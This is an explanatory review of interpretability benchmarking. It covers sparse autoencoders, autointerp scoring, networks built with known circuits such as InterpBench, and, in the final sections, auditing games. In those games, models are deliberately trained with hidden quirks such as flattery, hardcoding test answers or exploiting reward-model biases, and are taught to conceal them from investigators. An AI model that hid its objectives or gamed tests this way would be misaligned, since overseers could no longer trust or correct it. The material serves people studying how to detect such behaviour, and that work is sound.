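# Benchmarking interpretability methods: ground truth, held-out tests and scores that only track activation statistics

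## What interpretability methods claim and what a benchmark score stands for

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody specifies what each weight is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering in three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. An interpretability benchmark standardises the testing by fixing a set of networks, data and scoring rules, so that competing methods are tested in the same way. It should also score a true account of a network above a plausible but false one, which is the hardest part to achieve.

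### Units, circuits and scores

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the number, or vector of numbers, that a part of the network produces for a given input. A neuron is a part that outputs a single number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the idealised example of a neuron whose activation is large when the current token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. An activation trace lists the activations token by token, so that neuron's trace on "the blue car stopped" might be 0, 6, 0, 0.

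Real neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for better units. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate model that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) describes the basic version. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer vector h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original as x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the total size of h that pushes most of its entries to zero. Each entry of h is the activation of one latent, whose direction is a column of W_D. One latent might fire on "she", "her" and nouns for women. A latent may not correspond to a feature, which is a property of the input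 that the network itself represents.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and over 100,000 sentences of this type it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributed most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which move information between token positions. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

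They mainly used a refined form of activation patching. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on another input, and the researcher observes how the output changes. For example, a researcher can run the model on the Mary sentence, swap in one head's activation from a sentence with three unrelated names, and measure how far the preference for "Mary" drops. Ablation, a cruder related method, removes a component's contribution altogether by substituting zero, an average or a value from another input.

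An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to read through, so researchers hand the describing to language models. An explainer model sees passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description. A scorer model then gets the description and has to predict where the latent fires, and the quality of its predictions is the autointerp score. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compare several ways of computing it, of which three matter most here. Take the latent for "she" and "her":

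- Simulation: the scorer guesses the activation at every token, say high on "she" and zero on "spoke", and the score is the correlation between the guessed trace and the real one.
- Detection: the scorer sees whole passages and picks out those on which the latent fires, so it should accept one about a queen and her court and reject one about tax tables.
- Fuzzing: the passage arrives with some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks sit on the right ones, so a mark on "her" is correct and a mark on "opportunity" is not.

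Paulo and colleagues include examples they did not select for quality. A latent with almost exactly this description scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, described as covering nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, scored 0.68 and 0.56. Guessing would score about 0.5 on either test.

### Four kinds of claim

Papers that use these tools end up asserting one of four things:

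1. These components do the task (a circuit claim).
2. This direction represents this concept (a representation claim).
3. This description says when a unit fires (a description claim).
4. This account predicts what the model will do (a prediction claim).

The four claims need different evidence, and it is easy to collect evidence for one and then report another. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Its lowest rung is association (A goes with B), the next is intervention (changing A changes B), and the top is the counterfactual (on this particular input, changing A would have changed B). Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often describe associations as causes.

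Two experiments test a circuit claim. Ablating the circuit should remove the behaviour, and ablating everything outside it should leave the behaviour intact, a property called faithfulness. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating both experiments with the same number of random components, a control that is easy to run and easy to forget. A circuit that does no better than random components explains nothing. Even with this control, the results can be ambiguous. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that copy the name, other heads that normally don't do this took over. A small drop after ablation may therefore mean that the circuit is wrong, or that it is right and other components compensated for its loss. For this reason, Wang and colleagues also test for completeness (the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task) and minimality (it contains nothing irrelevant), and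 they report that their own circuit fails the hardest of their tests. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. When explanations are this incomplete, a circuit claim can be refuted only if someone has set the threshold for success beforehand. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) requires any claim about the internal cause of a model's errors to come with predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for success or failure.

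Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example of a representation claim. If a simple classifier can tell from a layer's activations whether the model is about to refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. The model may not use the information there, however, since an earlier layer may encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. Shifting the activations along the proposed direction and seeing refusals change is better evidence, though only for the conditions tested. If refusals don't change, the claim is false, and if much else changes too, the claim is in serious doubt. SAEBench checks for such side effects with a test that Karvonen and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark called RAVEL. The test alters the latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, then checks whether the model still says that Parisians speak French. Even a clean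 result supports "a representation of the concept" and not "the representation", because, as Barez and colleagues point out, there may be undiscovered structures that also steer refusal.

A claim about what a latent describes fails if, on ordinary text, the latent fires where the description excludes it or doesn't fire where the description covers it. For example, Karvonen and colleagues describe how a latent that looks like "starts with S" may fire on 95% of the tokens that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%, which other latents have absorbed. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from a latent's strongest activations do worse on its weaker ones, so a test that uses only passages with the strongest activations would miss the problem.

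A true description can also predict when a latent fires without explaining the latent's role in the computation. Conversely, a latent can have a clear causal effect even though the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Paulo and colleagues found one such latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B, which makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, so filtering latents by that score would have discarded it.

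The prediction claim is the most demanding of the four. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. *Pando* (2026) tests prediction by training a language model to follow a hidden decision rule over ten named fields. An agent sees the model's answers on ten random inputs and must predict its answers on the rest. Some agents also get the output of an interpretability tool on the same ten inputs, and if they predict no better than the agents without it, the tool has added nothing. Barez and colleagues propose the same comparison for human readers, subtracting the probability of a correct prediction without the explanation from the probability with it. If the difference is zero, the explanation fails as a prediction claim, even if readers find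 it convincing.

### Why the score is a proxy

In image classification, people label the photographs, and accuracy is the share of the classifier's answers that match those labels. Nobody can label the inside of a trained language model in this way. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) explain in *InterpBench* that, as a result, no one can validate a procedure for checking circuits on the models people care about. Validation requires testing whether the procedure separates true circuits from false ones, and the true circuits in those models are unknown.

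Researchers therefore measure proxies that they hope correlate with the ground truth. For SAEs, the usual proxies have been sparsity (how few latents are active at once) and the accuracy of the rebuilt activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE that uses one latent per input could rebuild every activation perfectly and explain nothing. In their comparison, the Matryoshka design scored slightly worse than its rivals on the usual proxies but was substantially better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents, so a team choosing by those proxies would have rejected it.

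Human judgement provides a partial check on automated scores. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the passages on which the latents fired, using 700 passages in total. Fuzzing agreed best with the ratings, at a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But the raters, like the automated scorers, could not see the mechanism and judged only whether a description fitted a text.

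A score can agree with human ratings without being repeatable, even though repeatability is a lower bar. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) reworded descriptions without changing their meaning and computed how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between latents, with 1 as the ideal. Detection reached 0.82 and 0.93 on their two models, while fuzzing, the favourite by human ratings, reached only 0.24 and 0.27. They note that they tested reliability and not validity. A comparison needs consistent scores, but those scores may still measure the wrong thing.

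Three public suites deal with the lack of ground truth in different ways. InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) that Gupta and colleagues trained to contain known circuits. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), compares methods for locating circuits and concepts on four tasks and five models, mainly by intervening on the models' activations. SAEBench rates SAEs on eight metrics, and Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs for the comparison. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a proposal for a competition on more advanced models, objects that the controlled settings of InterpBench and MIB limit what they can show about frontier systems. The objection is fair, but the limitation is hard to avoid because most networks whose mechanisms are known for certain were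 built to have those mechanisms.

### Three questions for any score

A proxy can still earn trust. Three questions do most of the sorting:

1. Does the score rise with the truth?
2. Does it survive new material?
3. Does it fall when the structure is destroyed?

Testing whether a method's explanation is true requires at least a few cases with ground truth, meaning an answer known independently of the method. MIB includes one network whose real circuit is known, so Mueller and colleagues can compare a method's ranking of connections with that circuit. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is chance). If a score favours wrong circuits when the right one is known, it shouldn't be trusted on networks whose circuits are unknown.

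New material means data that played no part in finding, tuning or selecting the claim. In MIB's private test set for the Mary-and-John task, the names and objects appear nowhere in the public training and test data. Even much smaller changes can make rankings unreliable. When van der Ben and colleagues drew fresh example passages from the same body of text, the ten latents with the highest simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. Average scores were stable across most of their conditions, so reporting only averages would have hidden the change in rankings.

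Destroying the structure requires a null model, which is a network, dictionary or signal that lacks the claimed structure but otherwise resembles the original. Joshi and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that autointerp scores can be high even on random structure. Paulo and colleagues ran this kind of check on another of their scores, which rates descriptions of how a latent affects the model's output. The scores for a trained SAE differed significantly from those for a randomly initialised SAE and from those for the same trained SAE with randomly assigned descriptions.

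Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a score would pass the others. For example, a score that measures only how often a latent fires would give similar results on fresh text. It might even drop on a random network, if latents there fire at different rates, but it would still carry no information about whether a description of the latent is true.

An invented metric, M, makes the problem concrete. Its makers say that M measures how meaningful a feature is. It takes a latent's activations and returns a number, and a higher number should mean a more meaningful feature. Their whole evidence is one correlation. For each of a thousand latents they record the activation trace a₁, a₂, …, a_T over one long text and compute its stability, that is, how closely each value resembles the next:

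r = Σ (a_t − ā)(a_{t+1} − ā) / Σ (a_t − ā)²

Here ā is the mean of the trace, the sum in the numerator runs over neighbouring pairs of tokens, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens. A latent that stays on through every French passage and off elsewhere has an r close to 1. The "blue" neuron, which jumps up for only one token at a time, has an r near 0. Across the thousand latents, M and r correlate at 0.8. The makers argue that real properties of a text, such as its language or topic, persist over many tokens while noise does not, so a metric that tracks persistence must also track meaning.

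Many properties of text do persist, which gives the argument some support, but the 0.8 relates two numbers that come from the same activations. None of the thousand latents had an independently known meaning, all the traces came from a single text, and the researchers never computed M on a latent from a random network.

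## Networks built to contain a known circuit

Someone benchmarking circuit methods can obtain a known answer by choosing a circuit first and then building a network that contains it. The builder gives the method under test the finished network but not the design, then scores the method's answer against the design.

### Compiling a program into weights

The design usually starts as a program in RASP, a small language that Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021. Its operations match what the two main parts of a transformer can do: the attention heads, and the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the vector at each position separately. A standard example, frac_prevs, reports at every position what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". On "c x a" it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3, in two steps:

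1. Write 1 at each position that holds an "x" and 0 everywhere else.
2. At each position, average the numbers written so far.

Tracr compiles such a program into the weights of a working transformer, without any training. David Lindner and colleagues describe it in *Tracr* (2023). *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains that rules about which positions to combine become attention matrices, and functions with a finite set of inputs become lookup tables. In frac_prevs, the first step becomes an MLP and the second an attention head in the next layer. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the program's variables occupy orthogonal directions of the activation vector, so they don't interfere with each other.

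The circuit is then known exactly, but the network contains almost nothing else. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero. A method that just listed every component with non-zero weights would do very well here but would be useless on an ordinary trained network, where practically every component has them. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) shows how readable compiled weights are. A model trained to write out the RASP program from the weights reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly.

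Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the activations, but components that were zero stayed zero. They also concede that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. Compiled networks are still a good first check, since a method that can't find a circuit in a network that contains nothing else probably has a bug.

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes how Friedman and colleagues went in the opposite direction, training a restricted kind of transformer that can be converted back into a readable program. The model learns its algorithm through gradient descent, but because of the restrictions, it is not an ordinary transformer either.

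### Training a network to follow a program

Interchange intervention training (IIT) uses gradient descent to train a network to implement a known program. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced it in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). The builder first assigns each variable of the program to a component of the network. During training, activation patching copies a component's activation on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). The builder makes the corresponding change in the program, and training penalises the network if its output differs from the program's.

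Suppose the program adds three numbers by computing a + b and then adding c. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 7. Swapping the source's value of a + b into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the sum of either input. If the assigned component in the network holds a + b, the same swap there also gives 12. If it holds b + c, the swap gives 1 + 12 = 13. Both networks add correctly, so training on sums alone could not distinguish them.

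Geiger and colleagues state that if a network has zero loss on these swaps, the program is a causal abstraction of it, meaning roughly that interventions on the network have the effects that the program predicts. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), an application to type 1 diabetes, repeats the guarantee. But IIT swaps only the components that the builder assigned to a variable, and the others can still affect the output.

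Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-component network that should compute 3x + 2. In one faulty version, component A holds 3x, as the program requires, but B holds x and C holds −x, although neither should affect the output. The network outputs A + B + C + 2, so its answers are always correct, as are the results of every swap on A. But swapping B's value from x = 4 into a run on x = 1 changes the output from 5 to 8. IIT never makes that swap. In a retrospective on the project, Gupta argues that the guarantee therefore fails, because the formal definition of abstraction that Geiger and colleagues cite also covers interventions on the unassigned components.

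Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), the method behind InterpBench, adds a penalty for exactly these effects. Write P for the program, N for the network, b for the base input, s for the source input and y for the correct output on b. V is a variable of the program, Π(V) the component assigned to it and U an unassigned component. An arrow marks a swap. The three loss terms are:

- Interchange loss = Loss(P(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s)). The network must respond to a swap as the program does.
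- Strictness loss = Loss(y, N(b; U ← s)). Swapping an unassigned component must leave the output correct.
- Behaviour loss = Loss(y, N(b)). The network must do the task when nobody intervenes.

"Loss" is cross-entropy when the output is a category and squared error when it is a number. For the 16 main networks, Gupta and colleagues gave the interchange and behaviour terms a weight of 1 and the strictness term a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. They updated each of these networks separately for each term. For 69 later networks, they added the three terms into one loss, which made training more stable.

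The builders also hid the circuit among more attention heads. Compiled networks usually have one or two heads per layer, while the trained ones have up to four, and the builders chose at random which heads would carry the circuit.

To check the result, they measured how often swapping a component changes the output. Under plain IIT, swapping components outside the circuit often changed the output. Under the strict version, no outside component in the 16 networks did so more than 9% of the time, and in 11 of the networks every circuit component changed the output essentially every time. The same measurement on GPT-2 small shows why they didn't want to rely on circuits found by hand. Swapping components inside the Mary-and-John circuit of Wang and colleagues changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, and some outside components had larger effects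 than some inside ones. Swapping the first-layer MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not studied, changed the output 99.9% of the time.

### Scoring the edges a method reports

With a known circuit, scoring looks easy. Treat the network as a graph whose edges are the connections between components, have the method rank the edges, and compare the top of the ranking with the true circuit. Suppose the network has 1,000 edges, of which 20 are true, and the method's top 40 contain 18 of them:

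| | True edges | False edges |
|---|---|---|
| In the top 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Not in the top 40 | 2 | 958 |

Recall, the share of true edges that the method found, is 18/20 = 90%. Precision, the share of reported edges that are true, is 18/40 = 45%. The false positive rate, the share of false edges that the method reported, is 22/980 = 2.2%.

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the list grows from no edges to all of them. When only one point on the curve is known, joining it to the two ends with straight lines gives an area of (1 + recall − false positive rate)/2 = (1 + 0.90 − 0.022)/2 ≈ 0.94. This score is high even though 22 of the 40 reported edges are wrong, because the false positive rate divides those 22 mistakes by all 980 false edges. With 10,000 edges in total and the same top 40, precision would still be 45%, but AUROC would rise to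 0.95.

AUROC has some value here. A random list of 40 edges would contain 0.8 true edges on average, so this method has clearly found something. But anyone studying the circuit has to work with a list of a particular length, and for that purpose precision and recall at a stated length are much more informative. This caveat applies to InterpBench's published comparison, which ranks methods by AUROC over edges.

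### How discovery methods fare

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on the 16 main networks. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output, patching edges and discarding those that barely matter. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. A variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients over several points to get a better estimate. Subnetwork probing (SP) learns a mask that keeps as few parts of the network as possible while preserving the output, and has separate versions for components and edges.

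ACDC did best overall. The table gives a p-value and an effect size for each comparison with another method. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen AUROC for ACDC is higher than a randomly chosen one for the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| SP on components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| SP on edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
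| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

Only the first two differences are convincing. Gupta and colleagues ran ten pairwise tests, and a standard correction for that would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. They conclude from the last row that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but 16 networks are too few to establish that. The clear gap between ACDC and component-level SP is new. An earlier comparison on a few tasks, including compiled ones, found no significant difference between them.

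EAP's poor result is harder to interpret. The gradients in the trained networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every swap test. Since EAP relies on gradients, it could have failed because of how the benchmark's makers trained the networks, and it might do better on networks that were not built to contain a known circuit.

Compiled networks were also easier for ACDC than trained networks. Its AUROC over components was at least as high on compiled networks for almost every task, and its AUROC over edges was at least as high for all but five. A developer who tuned a threshold on compiled networks would therefore be tuning it on an easier problem, where irrelevant components are easy to leave out.

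### Several circuits in one MLP

Each InterpBench network does one task, while the components of a real language model take part in many. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) tried to narrow this gap by training several circuits that all run through the same MLP. They hoped that its neurons would become polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. Such a network would be a natural test for SAEs, since a good SAE should separate the tasks.

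The researchers designed four tasks, such as checking whether parentheses balance and removing repeated letters, and put a token at the start of each input to indicate the task. Swaps between tasks could insert a letter into a parentheses problem, so they replaced such tokens with random ones from the right vocabulary. The data for the parentheses task also needed care because random strings almost never balance, so a network could reach about 99% accuracy by always answering "not balanced".

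They also found a possible loophole in the strictness loss, which originally swapped one unassigned component at a time. Two unassigned heads could both duplicate a circuit head's computation, and a later MLP could compare the copies and discard whichever one had changed, so swapping either head alone would appear to have no effect. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore swap each unassigned component with 50% probability, so that several often change together, and Gupta and colleagues adopted this for their later networks.

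The project ended before anyone had trained an SAE on these networks or checked that the neurons were polysemantic. Anders and Garriga-Alonso also point out that if an SAE doesn't find the expected features, the experiment can't show whether the SAE is bad or the training failed to put those features in the networks. Synthetic dictionaries avoid this problem because the researcher writes down the features directly, but they are less realistic.

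### Asking for an explanation as well as a location

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark for explaining what each part of a known circuit does. It uses 84 InterpBench networks with 163 circuit components. An agent, meaning a language model that can write and run code, receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. It must describe each component, assign it one of five role tags and work out the overall task. For frac_prevs, it should report that the MLP detects "x" and that the attention head averages the results. The correct answers come from the original RASP programs. Khan and colleagues left out the Mary-and-John task because an agent might remember the published answer.

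Their own agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening, with up to three attempts. They ran it with four language models:

| | Correct role tags | Description quality (0–1) | Correct task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The role tags are easier to get right than they look. The benchmark has 43 attention heads and 120 MLPs. The "aggregator" and "router" tags add up to 43, and the other three tags add up to 120. If heads have only the first two tags and MLPs only the other three, an agent could call every head an aggregator and every MLP a "mapper" and be right 64% of the time without examining the network. Qwen's 67% is hardly better than that.

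The task score has a different weakness, which is that an agent can often guess the task from the examples. Khan and colleagues compared their agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. Both identified 77% of the tasks correctly, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network. The free-text descriptions are the best evidence of the three. Two language models grade each description and the lower grade counts. These grades agreed substantially with those of human raters. The best agent's descriptions scored only 0.59.

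### Whether built circuits resemble natural ones

A method could do well on InterpBench and still fail on real models if circuits trained into a network differ in kind from those that arise by themselves. Gupta and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that they are similar. One compares the distribution of weights in networks for the frac_prevs task. The compiled network's distance from a normally trained one is 6.87, where 0 means identical, while the SIIT network's is only 0.16. This rules out the most obvious difference but is weak evidence about circuits, because shuffling all the weights would destroy the circuit and leave the distribution unchanged.

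InterpBench ran ACDC on SIIT, compiled and normally trained networks at many thresholds, removed whatever ACDC rejected and recorded the remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the results for SIIT networks correlated at 0.80 with those for normally trained networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled ones. At least by this ACDC-based measure, SIIT networks are more realistic than compiled ones.

However, a transformer trained normally may not learn the algorithm a programmer would write. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns that their RASP programs prescribe with those of transformers trained normally on the same tasks, and *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* reports that the two matched only partly for string reversal. The strictness loss is also designed to remove redundancy, whereas GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when others fail.

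The most worrying example comes from Khan and colleagues, whose ranking of agents on the InterpBench networks did not transfer to a normally trained language model. They tested three of their agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Meta's Llama-3-8B. Human raters judged Claude's descriptions correct for 8 of the 10 components and GPT-5.4's for 6. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the InterpBench networks, got 1 right and 7 wrong. Its descriptions often treated signals that only correlated with the answer as causes. This is a single circuit with ten components, so it can't settle whether such rankings transfer in general.

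Gupta and colleagues defend using these networks more modestly, to rule methods out. They argue that a method that can't recover circuits in such small networks won't give faithful results on large models. This is mostly reasonable, but EAP may be an exception. If the small gradients are a side effect of the training, EAP's failure here does not imply that it will fail elsewhere.

### More than one right answer

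The answer key may also list only one of several correct circuits, in which case the others would be marked wrong. In the decompiling experiment, Thurnherr and Riesen found that over 70% of the recovered programs computed the same function as the original, although only about 30% were identical to it. Requiring an exact match would reject many of the equivalent programs.

However, a benchmark should not accept every program with the right outputs. Computing a + b first and computing b + c first give the same sums, but the swap in the earlier example distinguishes them, giving 12 in one case and 13 in the other. So at most one of the two describes a given network. Other disagreements are only about the level of detail. "This layer adds three numbers" may be true of a network in which two heads each do part of the addition, so a benchmark has to fix the level at which it scores. InterpBench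 trained its circuits at the level of whole attention heads and did not control what happens inside a head, so it counts the whole head if a method reports only one part of it.

Some of the remaining problems lie in the circuits used as ground truth. In the network for the identity task, which just copies its input, swapping one of the official circuit components never changes the output. A method that leaves this component out is arguably right, but it loses points. Whether a component appears to matter can also depend on the type of ablation. Strictness training allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant, because a swap replaces the constant with itself, whereas zeroing the component removes it. In the network that compares open and closed tokens, swapping outside components had no effect, but zeroing the median one changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues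 say this may mean their circuits are not entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The choice of ablation also affects faithfulness scores, which are poor for the true circuit in some of these networks.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the tasks that were public in 2024 and wrote that some did not work as intended and others were pure memorisation. A builder who uses InterpBench should therefore repeat the swap measurements on each network, and drop or relabel any that fail, before counting a method's disagreements as errors.

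### Can a benchmark catch a researcher's mistakes?

Zach Furman has argued in an online essay that interpretability researchers shouldn't expect a benchmark to reveal their mistakes. In most of machine learning, researchers can work quickly and with weak statistics because a public test score will eventually expose a bad idea. Interpretability has no score for whether researchers now understand the inside of a network, so they have to ask themselves how they might be wrong and design a test that would show it. He cites a study in which scientists applied standard neuroscience tools to an old microprocessor whose workings are fully known, and got plausible results that failed to explain how the chip works.

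One of InterpBench's makers replied that the microprocessor study points to a solution, which is to require methods to succeed on systems with known answers. Researchers would then only have to worry about making the test system realistic enough, rather than about every possible source of error. InterpBench was based on this idea, and the maker still thought it could work with better execution.

Furman agreed that this was a good direction but saw a dilemma. We don't know which algorithm a naturally trained network has learned, but if we force it to learn a particular one, we don't know how realistic the result is. He thinks researchers therefore can't simply raise a score on InterpBench and trust that understanding has improved. The evidence supports him, since EAP may have failed because of the training, and Gemini's lead disappeared on a natural circuit. Still, known circuits do seem to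 catch some mistakes, because they revealed a difference between ACDC and SP that earlier comparisons had missed.

Gupta has since become more pessimistic than Furman. The retrospective calls the benchmark elegant but "completely useless", mainly because the approach doesn't scale. Getting it to work even on Tracr's small programs took far too long, and the number of possible interventions grows exponentially with the size of the network. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, so there are 2¹⁵⁶ combinations of components to swap. Training can sample only a tiny fraction of them, and backup behaviour could survive in any of the rest.

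## Planted behaviours and counterfactual experiments as ground truth

Knowing what a large language model does is much easier than training a known circuit into it. A benchmark builder can train an ordinary language model to behave oddly, keep the behaviour secret, and see whether someone with an interpretability tool discovers it. Or the builder can leave the model unchanged, edit its prompt and measure how its answers change. Both approaches work on models with billions of parameters, and they test whether a tool helps someone work out what a model does and predict what it will do. They can't test a circuit claim, because neither identifies the components that produce the behaviour.

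### The auditing game

Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted behaviour a model organism, and they often call the behaviour a quirk. The usual test is an auditing game:

1. Train a quirk into a model, and train the model not to admit to it.
2. Give the model and the tool under test to an investigator who doesn't know the quirk.
3. Score whether the investigator's report names the quirk.
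4. Repeat with an investigator who lacks the tool. The difference in success rates is the tool's uplift.

In 2025, Anthropic had four teams of researchers investigate a model with a hidden objective, and three teams found it. People who know the answer can't repeat the exercise, so later exercises use language-model agents as investigators.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 target models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 quirks. One quirk is constant flattery, another is a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third is hardcoding the answers to test cases when a programming problem is impossible. Every quirk appears in four models, because there were two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model to hide it. The planting used one of two kinds of data:

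- Transcripts: 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the quirk, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- Documents: 40,000 texts about invented evaluations in which the model showed the quirk.

At this stage, the models often admitted to their quirks when asked. To prevent this, Sheshadri and colleagues collected the admissions, rewrote them without the revealing parts, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. For half the models they used KTO, which also trains the model away from the original admissions, and these models hid their quirks better.

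The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 that can chat with the target and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it names ten candidate quirks, and it succeeds if a language-model judge finds the real one among them. Ten guesses is generous enough that an agent without access to the target might sometimes succeed by listing common faults such as flattery, so anyone copying this design should also run that agent as a baseline. Comparisons between tools are still fair, since every agent gets ten guesses.

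With chat alone, the agent won 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and needed no access to the target's internals. It drops the chat format so that the target continues a text, and a second language model supplies varied openings. When the agent had to write the openings itself, this technique did no better than chat.

Five other tools did use the target's internals, and their average effect depended on how the target was trained:

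| Quirk planted with | Hidden with | Average change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten answers only | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Rewritten answers only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

These averages understate how well the better tools work, because one of the five, which steers the target's activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Even so, reading internals helped on average with the first type of target and hurt with the last, a difference that a benchmark with only one of these types would have missed.

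A low score may also mean that the agent used the tool badly. On a target that hardcodes test cases, the SAE's output included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agents still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without the helper model, the agents never used it. An auditing game therefore scores the tool and the agent together, so a builder who wants to evaluate the tool itself should also score its raw output.

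### Auditing with natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text, and the other turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train the pair to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). This objective doesn't require the text to be true, and the texts often contain false details, such as quotations that never appeared in the input. An auditing game can test whether the texts are useful despite these errors.

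The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training had included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training). One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. To win, the auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, has to establish that the target has learned that its habits exploit documented biases of reward models; noticing chocolate in an omelette recipe is not enough.

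In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Those without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA clearly helped, although most audits still failed.

NLAs also helped auditors who could search all the training data. But when auditors could search only the pretraining data, which contains the invented study, they often found the study almost at once by searching for "reward model", and NLAs added nothing. SAEs trained on generic text didn't help in any condition. In an earlier version of the game, an SAE helped only if its training data included the invented documents, so it may have worked mainly as a search engine for those documents.

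Three features of the design make the result harder to interpret:

- The NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. The verbaliser might recall the study instead of reading it from the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who just wants the answer, but it does matter for a claim about what the activation contains. Giving the verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to separate the two explanations.
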